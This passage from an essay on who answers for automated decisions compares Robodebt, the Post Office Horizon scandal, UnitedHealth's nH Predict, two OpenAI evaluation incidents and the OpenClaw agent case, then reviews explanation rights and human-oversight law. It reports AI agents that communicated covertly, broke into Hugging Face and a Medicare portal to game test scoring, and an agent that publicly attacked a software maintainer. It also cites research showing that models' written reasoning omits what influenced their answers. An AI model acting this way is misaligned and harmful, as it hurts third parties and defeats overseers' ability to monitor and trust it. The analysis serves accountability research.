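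Nobody has yet shown that this proposal works. Zhu and colleagues apply it to two invented cases, one about an energy technology and one about public investment, which they say illustrate the design but do not show that it is effective. They also accept that a test of understanding may reward people for rehearsing answers.

The idea would be easy enough to apply to the address rule. The agency could require that at least one official can explain what the rule does and why the agency keeps it, and that her successor can do the same before she retires. For the learned parts of the model, the official could at least explain what the engineers had and had not tested.

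Cost is a more serious obstacle. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, developers had a target for how many changes they merged but none for how much of one another's work they understood, and written human review became less common. The benefit agency bought its software partly to save on staff, and under this proposal it would have to pay some staff to study decisions the software had already made.

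## What happened when people asked for an answer

An agency that saves money by not studying its own decisions may have to study them anyway once someone with enough authority demands an explanation. Such demands have reached the Australian welfare service, the British Post Office, the American insurer UnitedHealth, OpenAI, and an anonymous person who let an AI agent loose on other people's software projects. To compare the five cases, we can ask of each who wanted an explanation, whom they asked, what those people could say, how long it took, and whether what was missing was understanding, willingness, or an identifiable person.

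We can't tell from these cases how common the failure is, because we know about them through the scandals they became. Requests that were answered properly and failures that nobody noticed are both missing. The cases are more useful for finding out where in the process an answer was held up when people tried hard to get one.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for reclaiming money from people who had received welfare benefits, is the nearest real equivalent of the stopped payment. Officials had compared people's declared incomes with tax records for years. A discrepancy used to lead to a manual review of the file, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report posted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in September 2016, the system could raise a debt without that review.

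The system miscalculated debts because benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. For example, a student might earn 13,000 dollars between July and December, then claim benefit from January to June, when he had no work. If he could not produce his old payslips, the system divided 13,000 by 26 and treated him as having earned 500 dollars every fortnight, including those when he earned nothing. It then billed him for the supposed overpayment.

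Anyone who knew the rule could have explained this in two sentences. The government had hoped to use AI, but CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the data specialists at the national science agency doubted whether the data was good enough. The scheme used ordinary coded rules instead. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission calling the result "extremely rigid".

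Claimants were the first to ask. One was Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne. According to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), the benefits service, Centrelink, took $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017. Some claimants appealed to a tribunal, and from March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove that anyone owed money. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, did not change it. The commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", in a passage of its report reproduced in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department did not appeal the rulings, and few people heard about them because only appeals would have become public.

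The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked for an answer in 2017 and got a misleading reply. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* (2026) concludes that one of them, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled staff at the Department of Social Services who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. The NACC cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

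The department's lawyers could have supplied part of the answer earlier. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. Officials who never ask for the final version can keep saying that they have received no final advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments finalise such drafts within three months or record why they had not. Only two of its 57 recommendations specifically address automated decision-making, while thirteen address how government lawyers are chosen and trained and how they give, share and record advice. This suggests that the commissioner did not think the software was the main obstacle.

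In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A new government took office in 2022 and set up the Royal Commission, which heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commission reported in under a year and found that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal", a verdict the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the same day in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

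The new government explained its predecessor's system within months. This fits the critic's claim that answerability is lost because of power, but it is an easy test of that claim because the system had only a few simple rules.

What people had known was much less settled. The Royal Commission had criticised Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says the NACC cleared him of the allegation that he misled cabinet. The NACC was deciding whether six people had acted corruptly, a narrower question than the commission's. Still, two inquiries with many of the same documents could disagree about a minister's conduct even though nobody disputed what the software did.

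Getting answers also made punishment harder. The NACC decided not to refer either official to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence, and it noted that key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in criminal proceedings. A forum that can make people talk may have to give up using what they say against them. Someone who mainly wants to know what happened may accept that trade-off, but De Somerville, who had also wanted somebody to face charges, called the NACC's decision "grossly disappointing".

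After the commission published its 990-page report, Community Legal Centres Australia complained in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that debt letters still gave little information about why or how a person had come to owe money. Someone with a new debt might still not know the grounds for it, even though anyone could now read how the old scheme had worked.

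### Horizon

The British Post Office demanded answers about its accounting system from subpostmasters, who could not have known them. Subpostmasters run local branches as small businesses, and from 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that a branch was short of cash, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to explain the shortfall or cover it from their own money, and it prosecuted many who could do neither. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports around 1,000 wrongful prosecutions and convictions between 1999 and 2015.

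Jo Hamilton ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire. When her accounts showed a shortfall of about £2,000, she called the helpline and followed its instructions, and the shortfall doubled on the screen. She pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Many subpostmasters recall helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having this trouble.

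Elish's crumple zone fits this case better than it fits most of her own examples. Subpostmasters had even less control over Horizon than the pilots had over their aircraft, and they took the blame for years instead of weeks. They could not see the data that would have cleared them, because Fujitsu held it.

The law of evidence helped to keep the blame on subpostmasters. A prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record once had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement in 1999, on the Law Commission's advice, and the courts went back to presuming that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it was not. The change was meant to spare prosecutors from having to prove that every cash register and breath-testing device worked. But it came as the Post Office was introducing Horizon across the country, and it left subpostmasters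 to find evidence of faults in a system whose records belonged to other people.

The presumption gave "the system is accurate" more weight in court than it deserves as an answer. If a court had asked the Post Office to explain a particular shortfall, someone would have had to get the detailed transaction records from Fujitsu and go through them. The Post Office prosecuted many cases without doing this. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice invited evidence on whether to change the presumption.

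Fujitsu engineers knew that the Horizon system had faults and kept a log of known errors. It took until 2019, twenty years after the system was introduced, for the High Court to find that bugs could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. The finding came in a case that 555 claimants brought against the Post Office.

A public inquiry began the following year. By the time it published its first volume in July 2025, it had held 226 days of hearings, taken oral evidence from 298 witnesses and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*. The volume concentrates on compensation and the harm people suffered. The chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, called it a "real possibility" that thirteen people had killed themselves as a result. But the volume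 also states that senior and more junior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system was capable of errors. According to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*, witnesses had been very reluctant to accept this.

"Knew or should have known" covers two different failures. Executives who knew were withholding an answer. Those who should have known but didn't could truthfully have told a subpostmaster that they had no reason to doubt the system. That reply would have been as unsatisfactory as the one from Loi and Spielkamp's recruiter, and less excusable, because the executives could have asked the engineers, who had the information.

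The inquiry has promised to say which executives fell into which group. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists what senior people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew, and when, among the inquiry's subjects. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest date for the final report and described even that as deeply unlikely. It also reported that the police were waiting for the report before recommending charges, so the inquiry's delay was holding up the criminal process too, and some of the victims were likely to die first.

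Meanwhile, the Post Office has apologised. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, said in a statement (Post Office, 2025) that "lots of people made choices over two decades" and that the Post Office had not listened. His account of many people making choices describes the problem of many hands, and it may well be true. Railton became chairman long after the prosecutions ended, so he can apologise for the organisation but has no reasons of his own to give for them. A subpostmaster who wants to know why she was prosecuted still has to find the person who made the decision.

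### nH Predict

Most of what people know about Robodebt and Horizon, which were conventional programs, came out under legal compulsion. In a Minnesota case about a predictive tool, compelled disclosure has only just begun.

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are government-funded private insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital, by comparing her with earlier patients. In 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within one per cent of the length the tool predicted. UnitedHealth replied that it used the tool only as a guide, and not to make coverage decisions.

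Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the lawsuit his family joined, the insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after 19 days, although his doctors thought he needed more, and the family paid for about a year until he died. The lawsuit also alleges that when patients and doctors asked to see the tool's reports, staff refused, saying the reports were proprietary. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

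UnitedHealth's defence that the tool was only a guide strengthens the family's request for reasons. If the defence is true, a clinician decided in each case that the patient no longer needed care and should be able to tell the family why. If clinicians mostly followed the tool, the company needs to explain the tool to the family.

The family's case has got this far because the insurance plan said that clinicians would make coverage decisions. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrode them. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), which summarises a later ruling, the surviving claims were limited to breaches of the plan's own terms. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the court allowed the patients' lawyers to investigate the tool because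 their claim was about whether the insurer had kept its promise to use clinicians. Their access rested on the plan's wording rather than on a general duty of insurers to give reasons, so they might not have got it if the documents had said that software could decide.

Even with that route open, progress has been slow:

- The families sued in November 2023.
- In January 2026 their lawyers filed the *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), which asked the court to enforce ten requests for documents and four written questions.
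- A week later came UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), which runs to 50 pages.
- On 9 March a magistrate judge granted much of the request. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that the company must disclose records on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgement.
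- The company then needed longer to produce the documents, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) dealt with that request, which the families did not oppose.
- In September the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 October to name their experts.

Companies resist this kind of disclosure for ordinary reasons, such as cost and protecting trade secrets, so a long brief does not prove that UnitedHealth has something to hide. But nearly three years after the families sued, nobody outside the case can say how the tool treated any of these patients. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* takes the March order as a sign that courts may open up the inner workings of such tools. That would remove the secrecy, and the documents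 may then show the people with access whether there are reasons that a patient could weigh, or only a prediction and a list of similar patients.

Wiener's worry about explanations that come too late applies here, because Lokken died before his family sued. An explanation can no longer help him argue for another week of physiotherapy, though it may still bring his family compensation and help other patients.

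### OpenAI at Hugging Face and Medicare

In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that attackers had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not at first know that it had to answer for the break-in. Four days later, it concluded that its own agents had probably done it during a test.

It had records and a strong motive to find out. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs. After a brief investigation, METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

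Hugging Face therefore learned a good deal within six weeks, including a plausible reason why the agents did it, while subpostmasters waited twenty years to learn less. A defender of Matthias might point to the word "seemed", since the investigators still had to infer what the agents were after, despite having a far larger written record than most committees leave behind. But lawyers and historians also have to infer people's motives, and nobody says this means those motives can't be known.

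In the other incident, the injured party did not at first know there was anything to ask about. On 18 June, an OpenAI model under evaluation gained access to non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model was searching for answers and did not reach any personal health records. The company discovered the breach in August while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI told the government on 10 September by writing to a publicly available email address.

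For twelve weeks, no Australian asked OpenAI about the breach. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known if the company had not sent the email. A forum cannot ask about something it has never heard of. The woman whose payment stops can at least see from her empty bank account that something has happened.

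Kwon began with an apology. When the committee pressed him on why OpenAI had waited, he said the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He said the response was not good enough and that OpenAI would now tell people at once, even with partial information.

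His first reason is sympathetic, but it would let a company keep quiet for longer the less it understood what its system did. If OpenAI had said in August, "Our model got into your portal and we do not yet know why," that would have been a poor explanation, but Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could have started checking its systems that day. Kwon said that under the new procedure OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours.

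Kwon was also a better witness than the company spokesman imagined earlier, because he was senior enough to commit OpenAI to new procedures and had to face legislators who were angry with him. Sam Altman, who runs the company, declined to attend, and The Straits Times thought the hearing got less publicity as a result. His absence may have made less difference to the reasons legislators heard, since he would not necessarily have known more than Kwon about why staff sent that email.

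The amount of material also makes it hard to give an answer. Information Age reports that OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than half a million US dollars a day, and had already notified over 100 organisations. No group of people could read that much, and OpenAI was using its own AI models to help, so what it can tell the next organisation depends partly on what those models pick out. Burrell's third kind of opacity includes this problem of scale, which here makes it hard to find out what happened, before anyone can explain why.

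### The agent without a named operator

The OpenClaw case began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the free charting library matplotlib, rejected code from an account called MJ Rathbun. He turned it down because an AI agent had written it and the project requires a human to be involved. The agent then published a long post attacking him by name. Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the post accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

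Shambaugh could write to the agent and it would reply. It had posted an apology. When people said that its operator was responsible, the agent argued that an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent and that it had been instructed to behave better only after the event. Shambaugh reproduced this comment on The Shamblog. It was confused about who had deployed the agent, and he advised readers not to give it much weight. He kept asking for the operator. Nguyen and colleagues counted this situation among the conditions they found in OpenClaw, because the agent was the only party anyone could identify.

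He asked whoever ran the agent to come forward, anonymously if necessary, and to share the history of a file that OpenClaw calls the "soul" document, a page of plain English that sets out the agent's character. Both the operator and the agent can edit the file, and its history would show who had written each line and when.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh recounts the operator's explanation in a post that the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces. The operator had started the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent did. When the agent reported comments from other people, they usually told it something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they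 had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand, and did not know why the agent had written it. They did not explain why they left the agent running for another six days.

The soul document contains two lines instructing the agent not to stand down and to champion free speech, which makes the attack less surprising. But the operator did not know when those lines were added, or whether the agent had added them itself. According to a repost of a Slashdot story, the operator then deleted the machines the agent ran on. If that is right, nobody can now recover the history Shambaugh had asked for.

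Shambaugh can only estimate who was behind the attack. He puts the probability that the agent acted without direction at 75 per cent, that its operator ordered or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a human pretended to be an agent at 5 per cent. He bases these estimates on clues such as 59 hours of nearly unbroken activity. In an earlier post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he writes that it makes little difference whether a human directed the attack, because either way such attacks have become easy to carry out and hard to trace.

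He is probably right about the danger to other people, but what the operator owes him depends on whether they ordered the attack. An operator who ordered it should justify or repent of an act of malice, while one who only told the agent not to ask should explain why they thought that was safe. An anonymous operator can claim either, and he can't check the claim or ask a follow-up question that they are obliged to answer.

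The same episode included a failure that people quickly corrected. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. He complained, and within days the site withdrew the article and admitted what had happened, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh calls this an example of the system working. Nobody explained why the tool had invented the quotations, and he did not ask, because a reporter is supposed to check quotations before printing them. The comparison could support Vallor and Vierkant's argument, since Shambaugh accepted an apology from a person with a reputation to lose and paid little attention to the agent's. It helped just as much that the reporter could be identified, answered to an editor and had plainly broken a rule.

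### Where the answers got stuck

Robodebt and Horizon are strong evidence against the view that opacity is the main cause of lost answerability. People understood both systems, or could have with a few days' work, yet hundreds of thousands of Australians and hundreds of subpostmasters could not get an answer. The people in charge ignored rulings, misled an investigator, left advice in draft and prosecuted without fetching the records. Both cases fit Kroll's claim that inscrutability is usually somebody's choice, and Davies's account of arrangements that keep bad news from those who could act on it.

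The newer cases will not necessarily turn out the same way. An Australian claimant in 2017 might have found Robodebt as hard to understand as a neural network, and it took years of litigation and inquiry to show how simple it was. The agents' behaviour is less than a year old. Some of what seems mysterious in the OpenClaw case is due only to missing records, because an operator who kept the file's history and read the agent's posts could have told Shambaugh much more.

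But better records would not have made the agent cases just like Robodebt, where there was a rule to find, which a person had written for a reason. OpenAI had the records and wanted to know why the agents acted as they did, but its investigators could establish only what the agents seemed to be after. The OpenClaw operator was hiding their name and may have been hiding more, but it is quite believable that they did not know why the agent attacked a stranger. That is hard to reconcile with the theory that somebody always has the answer and is withholding it. OpenAI's disclosure of the Medicare breach, when it could probably have said nothing, also counts somewhat against that theory.

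Those who deny that there is a gap can point out that in each case a department, board, insurer, laboratory or hobbyist chose to rely on the system, so somebody always owed an answer. The people asking lacked a way to get it. The fullest answers came from forums that could compel witnesses and documents, or from a company that had embarrassed itself in public and decided to cooperate. Shambaugh had neither kind of help, and he got six days of silence followed by an unsigned statement.

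| Case | Who asked | Whom they asked | What those people could say | How long it took | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Claimants, a tribunal, the Ombudsman, a Royal Commission | Officials and ministers | The exact rule, and that lawyers had doubted it | Nearly seven years from the online launch to the commission's report | Willingness |
| Horizon | Subpostmasters, the High Court, a public inquiry | The Post Office and Fujitsu | That the system had faults which could cause shortfalls | Twenty years to the High Court's findings, and longer for what executives knew | Mostly willingness; in many single cases, records that nobody had fetched |
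| nH Predict | Patients' families, through a federal court | UnitedHealth | That the tool was only a guide | Nearly three years since the lawsuit, without a public explanation | Willingness; whether understanding is missing too is unknown |
| OpenAI at Hugging Face | Hugging Face and the public | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | What the agents did, and what they seemed to be after | Four days to learn whose agents they were, six weeks for the reports | Some understanding |
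| OpenAI at Medicare | An Australian parliamentary committee | OpenAI's chief strategy officer | What happened, and why the company was slow to report it | Twelve weeks until the government knew, nearly four more until the hearing | Willingness to speak before the facts were clear |
| OpenClaw | The maintainer whom the agent attacked | The agent, then its anonymous operator | How they had set the agent up, but not why it attacked him | Six days | An identifiable person, and understanding |

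## Whether explanations, human oversight and audits restore answerability

The maintainer whom the OpenClaw agent attacked had no right to a reply, and the Australians who received debt letters waited years for a Royal Commission. Lawmakers have tried to make answers easier to get by giving people a right to an explanation, requiring humans to oversee automated systems, having inspectors examine them, and letting victims sue. The benefit agency could comply with any of these rules and still not tell the claimant why her payment stopped. If she sued, she might get money but no explanation, and human oversight might give her only the signature of someone who approved the result.

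### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria when it refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had reason to ask why she was refused.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Scholars argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Goodman and Flaxman thought it did. Wachter and colleagues objected that the passage about explaining a particular decision is only in the law's preamble, which is not binding. Selbst and Powles thought this was the wrong question, because the law's various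 rights together required explanations in practice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, settled much of this in February 2025. According to its *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her how far the result would have changed with different data, but handing over the algorithm is not enough. CDBF, a centre for banking law in Geneva, reports that a court in Vienna had wanted the customer to receive, among other things, the mathematical formula behind her score. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the Court of Justice thought neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would explain much to her.

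A company also can't refuse just by calling the information a trade secret, as UnitedHealth's staff allegedly did with nH Predict. It has to show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

The ruling would help the claimant whose payment stopped, because the agency would have to tell her that it had used her address and how. It might add that the payment would have gone through at her old flat. The judgment's words "actually applied", quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, also mean that a plausible letter written by a language model would not satisfy the court.

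It is less clear that the agency would have to tell her why moving house should count against her. If an employee once wrote the address rule to catch a particular kind of fraud, the agency applied a principle it can describe. If the software learned the rule from old cases, the agency may be able to say only that people who moved had been overpaid more often.

A right to an explanation also doesn't guarantee that a person will get one. An Austrian court had already ruled, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by giving the customer neither the information nor an adequate statement of why it could not. She then had to ask another court to enforce that decision, and that court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do, a process few people would go through over ten euros a month.

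### Article 86

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, lets a person demand one from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output has legal or similarly serious effects on her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits as high-risk, so the stopped payment fits well.

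The phrase "main elements of the decision" is promising because the earnings limit is surely one of them if it was the ground for the stop. The part about the system's role is easier to satisfy with a useless statement such as "the system produced a score, which an official then approved".

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. AlgoSoc takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first, and Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that consumer credit law displaces Article 86 for credit scores. The article therefore matters most where a human formally makes the final decision, since the GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly cover those that involve no human. An agency that had a caseworker click "approve" on every stop might escape the GDPR's rules but would still have to explain itself under Article 86. (Even that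 escape is uncertain, because in 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.)

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. It did not list Article 86 among them, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the regulation left unchanged began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, and for systems like the agency's these take effect only on 2 December 2027. A court may have to decide whether the right has any effect before then. Public authorities that already use such systems have until August 2030 to comply with the Act.

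### What an explanation lets someone do

Górski complains that customers tend to get explanations with too little information, such as that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as a set of mathematical weights. He gives the example of a borrower who learns that being 55 contributed 40 per cent towards her refusal, or that she would have got the loan at 50. This might help her prove age discrimination, but she can't change her age to get the loan, and she still doesn't know whether the lender had any good reason to take it into account.

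Górski wants courts to interpret the right to an explanation more broadly, so that a lender also has to give a legal justification for its decision, which an account of the software's calculations can't supply. His proposal would give the claimant much of what she wants. On its own, it would also let the agency have a lawyer write a justification months later that had nothing to do with the stop. The Court of Justice requires the explanation to cover what the company actually applied, which would prevent this, so the two requirements work best together.

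Even a true statement about what would have changed a decision can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who makes the changes that her bank says would have got her the loan. By then she is two years older, and with a complicated model that may be enough to get her refused again.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what a person would need in order to get a decision overturned. They distinguish three decisions that are easy to confuse. Applied to the stopped payment, they are:

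- The decision that is right given the facts. Let y be 1 if the payment really ought to stop and 0 if it ought to continue. The right decision is simply y, but the agency cannot observe y directly.
- The best decision the agency could make from the claimant's true details, x. It would stop the payment if the probability p(x) that y is 1 were above some threshold τ.
- The decision the agency actually makes. Its software has only an estimate of that probability, p̂, and only the details on file, x̃, so the agency stops the payment if p̂(x̃) is above τ.

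The agency can therefore go wrong because the file contains a mistake, because the model estimates badly, or because someone with a suspicious-looking record is honest. Data alone cannot settle how high to set τ, because that is an ethical choice about how many honest people may lose their money.

Suppose the agency tells the claimant that her payment would have continued if she hadn't moved. She may reasonably think that moving one street away should make no difference. If she is right, the software is wrong about one of the two addresses, but perhaps its mistake is that it would have continued her payment at the old one. Freiesleben and colleagues show that several standard kinds of explanation have this weakness. They reveal that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the person's case, which is not enough to overturn the decision in that case.

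They recommend three kinds of evidence instead. The claimant could show that a detail on file is wrong, for example that her March earnings included back pay. She could produce evidence that the software never considered and that outweighs the rest, such as a letter from her old landlord. Or she could show that other models, equally well supported by evidence, would have allowed the payment. They argue that European law already gives people rights to some of this evidence.

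This practical account of how to win an appeal does not, by design, cover disputes about the agency's own standards. None of this evidence would help a claimant who objects to the earnings limit itself.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Language models may offer an easier solution, provided that the reasoning they can write out before answering describes what actually led to the answer. If the benefit agency used such a model, the official could read this text, called a chain of thought, and pass on the reasons.

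In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. In the other cases, the chain of thought left out something that had evidently changed the answer.

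These models are now old. The test may also underestimate how much the written reasoning reveals on harder tasks, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing out its reasoning. But newer models are not necessarily easier to read. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability, roughly how well people can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning, had fallen.

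In the agency's case, the hint could be the claimant's change of address. The model might stop her payment because she had moved, but write only that her earnings looked too high. The agency could check this by rerunning her claim with the old address. If the payment then went through, her earnings were not the whole reason, and an official who sent her the model's explanation would be giving her a false one. Without some such check, the chain of thought is only a possible reason for the decision, and the official should not present it as the actual one.

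### The official with a stop button

The AI Act also relies on people to catch AI systems' mistakes. *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret, ignore or reverse its output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

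The EU has postponed Article 14 along with other rules. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The EU's stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the human who supervises it. Green would make agencies show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and submit this justification to democratic review. The agency's director would then have to give reasons before anybody lost money,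 which is better than leaving a caseworker to find reasons afterwards.

Some of the evidence on overseers is encouraging. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, studied people doing simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes missed a problem or gave bad advice. Participants who were told they would be accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions overlooked fewer of the problems the aid missed, and followed its bad advice less often, than participants who were not held accountable. So expecting to answer for a decision can make someone check the machine more carefully.

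However, the effect of accountability depends on what a person has to answer for. A caseworker whose manager asks only how many cases she clears in an hour is accountable for her speed, which gives her no reason to open the file. The experiment also took place in a laboratory, where participants could check the aid by looking at other instruments. Checking might take more work at the benefit agency, such as telephoning an employer.

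Adding a human doesn't always improve the decisions either. Hill cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of experiments, which found that humans and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did help on some tasks, but an agency can't assume that adding a caseworker will make its decisions more accurate.

### Being able to intervene and having judged

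Suppose the caseworker has all the powers in Article 14. She can reverse any stop, she knows that the software makes mistakes, and her manager has told her to speak up. She looks at the score, sees nothing odd and approves the stop. She was in control throughout, but she may not have formed her own view on whether this woman should lose her rent money.

Walton (2026) argues from a similar case in *The Decision No One Authored*. A firm trains software on its old hiring records to find "high performers", and a recruiter reviews the ranked list. She can override the ranking, and the firm can say who approved each candidate. But she never examined what the software counts as a high performer, so she adopted someone else's idea of merit, or perhaps no one's. Walton says the decision lacks authorship, which requires someone to exercise judgement about what the system is for, what standards its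 results must meet, whether they have met them, whether to act on them, and what final form the decision takes.

Walton is an independent researcher who runs an AI company, and his paper has not yet been peer reviewed. It makes a useful distinction, and although it may seem to demand too much, Walton can accept that no caseworker has ever judged everything for herself. He asks who settled each matter, with what authority, and whether anyone can reopen it. Before the agency bought any software, caseworkers applied an earnings limit that parliament had set, and nobody thought this made their decisions hollow. There is a good answer to Walton's questions for the earnings limit, but there may be none for the weight given to a change of address, because the caseworker thinks the engineers judged it reasonable and the engineers left it to the training data.

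One way to tell whether an overseer has judged a case is to ask her what would have changed her decision. A caseworker who replies "a payslip showing that the March figure included back pay" has considered the claim. If she can only reply "a lower score", she was able to intervene but did not judge the case, and her approval gives the claimant someone to complain to but no reasons for the decision.

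Hill describes the same difficulty among executives. His "formation–authorisation gap" is the difference between the grounds someone needs to approve a decision properly and the grounds that reach her. An executive who has good test results for an opaque system, and knows what those results leave out, may be in a better position than one whose briefing omits the limits of an explainable system.

### Giving the reasons beforehand

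Asking a caseworker to judge every claim afresh would use up most of the time the software saves. The problem is worse with AI agents, because an agent may take dozens of small steps in an hour, and a person who approves each one might as well do the work herself. Baum and colleagues think looking for patterns in the results isn't enough either, since some harms become visible only after many steps have added up.

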